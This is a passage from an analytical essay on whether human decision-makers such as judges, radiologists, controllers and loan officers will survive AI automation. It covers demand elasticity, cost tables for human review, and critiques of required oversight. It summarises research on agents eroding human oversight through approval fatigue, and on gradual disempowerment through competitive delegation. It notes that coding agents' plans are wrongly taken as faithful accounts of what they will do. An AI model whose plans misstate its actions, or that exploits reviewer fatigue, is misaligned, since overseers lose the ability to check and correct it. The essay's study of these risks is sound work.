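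Controllers don't fit the theory about narrow jobs, because separating aircraft is most of what they do. The history of telephone operators helps to explain why. Operators connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. The technology to replace them dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the links between switching calls and almost everything else the company did. According to the Richmond Fed, managers also thought that operators offered a flexibility and a level of service that no machine could match. AT&T's dominance may have helped it to wait, but the links alone would have slowed any firm. Air traffic control has similar links, because sectors, procedures and traffic limits are all designed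 for human controllers.

When a job includes many duties, the employee is more likely to keep the job than to keep any one decision within it. A judge who no longer set bail would still run trials. California's 2018 bail law would have taken easy release decisions away from judges without eliminating any judgeships.

### Demand for the service

Whether partial automation destroys jobs depends largely on demand. In Bessen's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, 2019), the number of workers equals the amount people buy divided by the amount each worker produces. Competition turns productivity gains into lower prices. A 1% rise in productivity then changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so jobs grow when ε is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

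Bessen's rough estimates for three American industries show how far elasticity can fall.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century each cotton worker's output rose almost thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. Once people had all the cloth they wanted, a further 10% gain in productivity eliminated nearly 10% of the jobs. An industry can therefore add workers for decades while it automates and then lose them as it automates further.

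American radiology still seems to be in the early phase, because doctors ordered far more scans once digital images made results faster. Breast screening has less room to grow, because the programme decides whom to invite and how often.

Growing demand can preserve jobs only while people still do part of the work, as Bessen argues. In trading, faster and cheaper markets brought far more trades, but the extra trades created no work for floor brokers because machines handled all of them. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a period when machines could do only part of most jobs, and Bessen limited his own forecast to ten or twenty years.

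### What seven chosen cases cannot prove

The seven sectors in the table were chosen because they differ in competitive pressure and time pressure, so it is not surprising that both seem to matter. A random sample of occupations might have made other features look more important.

The comparison also has nine candidate features, including whether anyone can measure the errors, but only seven sectors to test them on. Several of the features occur together. Courts have no rivals, a legal mandate, disputed rules and errors that nobody can count, and any one of these might be enough to keep the judge. Each row also summarizes many decisions. Lending would look like securities trading if its row covered only credit cards, and much more like the courts if it covered only loans to small shops.

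It is hardest to show that a human role will last, because a sector where people still decide may have durable reasons for it or may just be automating later than the others. In 1990, people decided most mortgage applications, and before September 2026 no company could sell European screening programmes a certified product that cleared mammograms on its own.

Comparisons within one sector are stronger evidence because most other things stay the same. The car loan experiment is the best example, and the Chinese lender that removed its loan officers and later hired new ones is another. The seven cases offer no comparison as clean for liability or legal mandates. If New York let hospitals clear normal mammograms without a radiologist while neighbouring states did not, researchers could see how many hospitals dropped the human reading and whether insurers stopped any from doing so.

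## Whether these features would survive more capable AI

The clinic in the invented example kept its reviewer by a margin of $10 a scan, because its software got three scans in 10,000 wrong. Suppose a better model gets only three in 100,000 wrong, while her skill, her wages and the cost of each mistake stay the same.

| Per scan that she reads | Present software, she reads every scan | A tenth of the errors, she reads every scan | A tenth of the errors, she reads only the 1% that the software flags |
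|---|---|---|---|
| Loss she prevents | $45 | $4.50 | $225 |
| Loss she causes | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Wages | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Clinic's gain from keeping her | $10 | –$30.50 | $190 |

If the algorithm made a tenth as many errors, a reviewer who reads every scan would prevent $4.50 of loss and cause $5, so the clinic would do better without her even if she worked for nothing. More training would not change this much, because even a reviewer who caught every error and never spoiled a right decision would save only $9 a scan. Higher stakes would not help if her own mistakes became more expensive too, since with both kinds of loss 20 times as large, she would prevent $90 and cause $100. Only P, the penalty or lost business that the clinic avoids by having a person, could justify keeping her on every scan, and it would have to be worth at least $30.50.

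The last column shows the case where the software flags the scans it is uncertain about and half of its remaining errors are among them. The reviewer's work is then worth more per scan than before, but the clinic needs only 1% of her hours. The number of scans would have to increase a hundredfold to keep the same staff busy. If the software is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, it is no more likely to be wrong on the flagged scans than on the others, and reviewing them isn't worth the cost either.

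Some errors won't fall to a tenth of their current rate however capable the model is, because the software lacks the information it needs to avoid them. Insurers also fear that a faulty update will repeat one mistake in thousands of places on the same day, a danger that an average error rate can hide.

Laws, insurers, customers and the need for someone who can take over when the machine fails all help keep humans in decisions. So do the breadth of a job, a lack of competition and information that the software doesn't have. More capable AI would weaken these protections at very different speeds.

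### The rest of the job

Software that marks a nodule still leaves the radiologist to call the surgeon. An AI agent, which carries out tasks of many steps by itself using e-mail, databases and other programs, could find the patient's earlier scans, check whether her doctor had ordered the right examination and answer the surgeon's questions at any hour. The theory that a worker becomes more valuable as she concentrates on her remaining tasks applies only if she still has tasks left to do.

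A job can disappear before machines do all of it, because the tasks left to a person may become too few or too irregular to fill a post (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*). In Indian call centres, voice agents increasingly handle password resets and payment reminders, and people take the calls that the agents can't resolve. The same paper describes companies that automated customer service too aggressively and reversed course because quality fell, so employers sometimes misjudge how much a person was adding.

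AI agents also weaken the advantage people get from private information. Earlier software could use only what someone had typed into the file. An agent can ask a baker applying for a loan why her supplier sued her, request photographs of her oven and phone the supplier. It may still miss what a banker learns from twenty years in the same town.

So far, employment figures show little of this. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the work of nearly 900 American occupations into 99,157 subtasks. They had language models rate how much of each subtask AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to the arrival of agents. One of the ratings excluded work where people keep an advantage because it requires physical presence, trust between people, legal authority or expert judgement that is hard to put into words.

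Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the occupations that became more exposed to AI lost no jobs overall compared with the others. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points of extra exposure on a 100-point scale, mostly in office and customer service work. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the change. They date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026, so the data cover only half a year of that use and can't show much about how agents affect jobs.

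### Legislators, insurers and certifiers

A law that forbids leaving scans unread by a person makes P larger than any wage, so the software's accuracy doesn't matter while the law stands. But legislators can loosen or tighten rules quickly, as the EU did when it postponed its oversight duties and California did when it restricted AI in arbitration. A statute is therefore strong protection only while its supporters can keep it in force. The right to a judge is safer than most protections because many countries have written it into their constitutions.

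Insurers will probably respond to evidence. They exclude diagnoses by software alone mainly because they can't estimate the losses, and each year that European programmes use software like Vara's will give them data. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability for its retinal test under narrow conditions. If autonomous tools build up a good record, liability could even discourage human review, because a patient might sue a hospital whose radiologist overruled software that was right. That may take many years in medicine, where one lost case can make companies across a whole market cautious.

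Aviation certifiers will probably be the last to change. Better AI wouldn't shorten the nine years of American traffic a regulator would need to count collisions directly. It might help engineers write conventional software and prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Regulators could accept such software sooner than a neural network, but somebody would still have to decide whether the specification covers every storm and radio failure.

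### Green's objection to required oversight

A law can require human oversight without protecting anyone, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Governments know that algorithms have caused injustices, so they allow an algorithm only if a person oversees it. If people can't oversee it effectively, the requirement shields the algorithm from scrutiny without preventing the harm.

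In the clinic's terms, the law sets P high enough to keep a reviewer who corrects almost no errors. Better software strengthens Green's objection, because rare errors are harder to watch for. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it, rather than remove the reviewer and carry on.

Other researchers think that organisations can make oversight work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. In its account, success depends on design, including skilled and motivated people, software that shows its uncertainty and an organisation that supports both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) starts from four conditions. An effective overseer must have the power to change the outcome, understand the situation well enough, control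 her own conduct and have intentions that fit the task.

These conditions help to explain the failures in the seven sectors. In April 2003 the Patriot officer could have stopped the interceptor, but he didn't know that the missile on his screen wasn't real. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal has the power and knowledge to recall the woman, but the tag gives her little reason to look closely.

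*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining several kinds of oversight according to the stakes. People could approve each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people, monitor the rest in real time, and stay "over the loop" by setting the whole system's objectives and reviewing its overall results. The paper also gives two tests of whether control is real. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. It finds that an Indian ration shop that denied food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, failed both tests because the system took no account of the constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

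These proposals show that some oversight fails for reasons that designers could fix, but they are mostly frameworks, and Green demands evidence. A regulator could test both positions by making organisations publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch, and could withdraw permission for systems whose reviewers catch too few. Few of the rules in the seven sectors come close to requiring this.

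### Reviewing an agent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight assume software produces one output, such as a score, and a person receives it. An agent gives the reviewer much more to check. Suppose an agent handling a mortgage application requests documents, phones the employer, corrects an income figure that looks like a typing error, orders a valuation and drafts an approval. If it takes 40 steps and the underwriter needs half a minute to check each, the review takes 20 minutes. If she reads only the draft, she may never learn that the agent changed the income figure.

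Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also produce reasoning, plans and actions faster than users can read them. Users get less practice at the work itself, a problem that Bainbridge described for older machines. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach later models that careless work is good.

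Some of the evidence comes from studies of programming, where experienced developers who supervise coding agents often treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Software development is a fairly good guide to mortgage files, which also involve many small steps, but a poor guide to bail hearings. One source is a position paper that relies partly on people's own reports of fatigue, so it shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

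Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotation of reviewers, training in the signs of fatigue and regular practice without the agent. In the rule, these measures raise the share of errors that a reviewer corrects, but because they take time, they also raise the wages per case and the delay. An air traffic provider could bear that, but a card company whose rivals skip the pauses would be at a disadvantage.

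### Do people insist on people?

Customers and voters can keep a person in a decision that no longer needs one. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first with AI as it is and then with AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with present AI and 58% with the better and cheaper AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Much of the resistance would therefore fade if people came to believe that AI was better.

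For about 12% of occupations, participants objected on moral grounds however well the AI performed. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists how repugnant people found the use of AI in different occupations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, administrative law judges and hearing officers 5.62, and file clerks 2.17. Of the seven human roles, only judges appear near the top of that list.

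Other surveys have similar findings about judges. Fast Company's *People are most worried about AI replacing these 2 jobs* reports that a Max Planck Institute study of 10,000 people in 20 countries, covering six occupations, found the most concern about AI doctors and judges and the least about AI journalists. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, 2025) found that people view AI less favourably in parole decisions than in matching refugees with places to live. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants did not oppose AI, but that most of those who did would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Such opponents may be few, but they matter in politics because better software won't change their minds.

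Surveys are weak evidence of what people will do. Riley says in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may be less comfortable once automation starts. They may also become more comfortable, as borrowers did with automatic card approvals. And preferences matter only if people can act on them. A woman whose screening programme uses software to clear her mammogram has no other programme to choose, and she doesn't see a price, so she can't offer to pay $30.50 more.

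A weak human role may also be enough to satisfy the public. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for teams of people and AI, and 3.02 for AI agents alone. Participants could support a great deal of AI involvement as long as a person shared the responsibility. A company can meet that condition with a reviewer who signs what the software proposes, and customers would have trouble telling that reviewer from one who shares the decision.

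### Ways round a protected profession

Even if the law, insurers and the public all continue to support a profession, its clients may turn to AI for advice. Most protection covers formal acts, such as signing a report, issuing a judgment or charging an insurer. Advice is much harder to reserve for professionals. A surgeon won't operate based on a chatbot's reading of a scan, but the patient can ask the chatbot whether to get a second opinion on the radiologist's report. Some places ban AI-enabled legal advice, which *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. A ban can stop a company from selling such advice, but it can hardly stop someone from asking a general AI model about her lease.

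Capable AI could leave courts with less work even if judges keep the authority to decide every case that reaches them. If both sides of a contract dispute ask AI models who would win and get the same answer, they may settle right away. Criminal defendants cannot end a case by settling privately, so the criminal judge's role is safer than the civil judge's.

New entrants can comply with the rules while using far less human work. A company could buy radiology practices, have software draft every report and employ one radiologist to sign what five used to write. This would satisfy any law that requires a signature, and established practices would then have to do the same or lose hospital contracts. Fortuna Arbitration goes further by issuing awards without a human, but its legal basis is weaker.

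Countries with looser rules can draw work away from stricter ones, though more easily for reading images or settling commercial disputes than for work that must be done in person. They also produce evidence, which is probably the larger effect in medicine and takes about as long to gather as a trial would. If German programmes adopt autonomous triage and their cancer registers show no rise in interval cancers over several years, Mitchell Katz will have a much stronger case in New York, while a rise would strengthen his opponents' case.

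### Someone to take over

People also keep a role as backup for when machines fail. An organisation must then either pay for the practice that daily work no longer provides or accept that its staff will lack the skill to take over. An air traffic provider could put controllers in simulators one day a week, which would take about a fifth of their working time. A monopoly can afford that expense, but a trading firm would cut it.

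The supply of experts could shrink before anyone decides to automate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and individuals who expect automation invest less in human skill, which makes automation more necessary. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have had that effect, but radiology programmes still fill almost all their places. The fall in young workers that Dominski and colleagues found is mostly in office and customer service jobs, so there is no sign yet that AI is causing a shortage of future controllers or radiologists. Such a shortage would take a decade or two to notice and as long again to repair.

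The main substitute for a human fallback is a second machine, but it adds little if it learned from similar data and fails on the same unusual case. People make different mistakes from the software, which is a reason to keep them even when they are less accurate, provided they stay in practice.

### Three views of where this leads

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff, satisfy its insurer and wait for the regulator, and a more capable model shortens few of these steps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why adoption is slow where mistakes are serious. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well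 in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

Of the seven sectors, radiology and air traffic control support their view. So do the first results of the group's own tests, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Their weakest step is to assume that institutions generally change slowly. Mortgage lenders, for example, moved most eligible loans to automated underwriting within about four years, once refinancing waves made the manual process too slow. Their view is also about the pace of change, so it would be consistent with a human role that lasts twenty years and then ends. They don't defend every existing role. They want institutions to reform, and they criticise people who treat today's professions as fixed.

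In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and supplementary if growth can continue without it. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work because computing power has better uses.

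Pay then has a ceiling. If $12 of computing can reproduce an hour of a clerk's work, no employer will pay her more than $12 for it. Suppose that all human work is worth 10 units of computing power. As the machines' supply grows from 10 units to 990, labour's share of income falls from half to 1%, although nobody's pay has fallen. Restrepo lists judicial work and customer support as possibly supplementary, and national security as a bottleneck. In his model, human judges could therefore survive because an economy doesn't need ever more judging, rather than because of their legitimacy.

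The strongest support for Restrepo's premise of abundant computing is its past growth, from about 10¹⁵ operations a second worldwide in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now. The rest of his argument is a theorem, and its weakest assumption is that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that nobody would accept machines in place of athletes, because spectators value human struggle. They also doubt that computing will keep growing this fast, and cite an estimate that people would stay cheaper than machines for decades in many tasks that computer vision can already do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that physical work may stay human for a long time if machines need enormous computing power to do it.

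Kulveit and colleagues worry about control more than wages. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who could refuse an order. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and states face the same choice in defence. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, so people can lose control without anyone wanting that. Companies that profit from automation can then use their wealth to change the laws that slow it down.

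The best historical evidence offered for this argument is that governments that live on oil revenue and need little tax tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Securities trading and missile defence are clear examples of the competitive part of the mechanism.

The argument is weakest where it moves from single sectors to society as a whole. People lost their place in trading and card approvals, but investors got cheaper trades and some poorer households got mortgages. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people benefited because they were still customers with money to spend, and that the test will come when fewer people earn any. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out protest, conflict and societies' ability to notice what is happening and change course. Californian voters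 did stop the 2018 bail law, but the long talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty, so resistance is least effective in sectors where rivals pose the greatest danger.

Over the next few years, Kapoor and colleagues' account best fits courts and air traffic control, while Kulveit and colleagues' best fits trading and missile defence. Restrepo's model concerns a more distant economy, but it is useful now as a warning that a human role can last while the people in it earn a shrinking share of the economy's income.

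### The most and least secure roles

The order below, from most to least secure, is a judgement about decisions and not about the number of jobs.

| Human role | Outlook | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in criminal trials and sentencing | Most secure | The public goes on wanting a named person to answer for punishment |
| Air traffic controller | Secure for a decade or more | Certifiers keep demanding long experience with live traffic |
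| People who set strategies and limits at trading firms | Fairly secure, but few | Regulators keep holding executives responsible |
| Radiologist who reads general scans | Presence secure, decisions less so | No tool can vouch for a whole scan, and insurers keep their exclusions |
| Missile operator | Presence secure, veto weak | Attacks stay too fast for anyone to check each target |
| Radiologist who reads flagged mammograms and decides on recalls | Insecure | Programmes soon learn which recalls were false alarms, so they can test software on them |
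| Loan officer who handles exceptions | Least secure | AI agents learn to gather the information that officers now gather |

The information loan officers gather is almost their only protection from automation, because lenders compete, can measure officers' mistakes and are seldom legally required to use a person. The officers at the Chinese lender gathered this information in online interviews, which a conversational AI agent could also conduct. A lender could randomly assign applicants to officers and agents and soon learn which did better. The forecast that agents could replace officers would be wrong if borrowers told a machine less than they tell a person or lied to it more readily, or, for large business loans, if customers refused to deal with an agent.

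Judges are protected from replacement in several ways. They have no competitors, constitutions and statutes reserve the decision for them, and the moral objection to automating their work doesn't seem to depend on how well the machine performs. Drafting software is a greater threat to their control over decisions than replacement is. A judge who signs AI drafts unchanged would keep her office, salary and legal authority, and the public would see the same person on the bench. Courts could detect this by recording how often judges alter the drafts and in which kinds of case. The Los Angeles pilot would be a good place to start.
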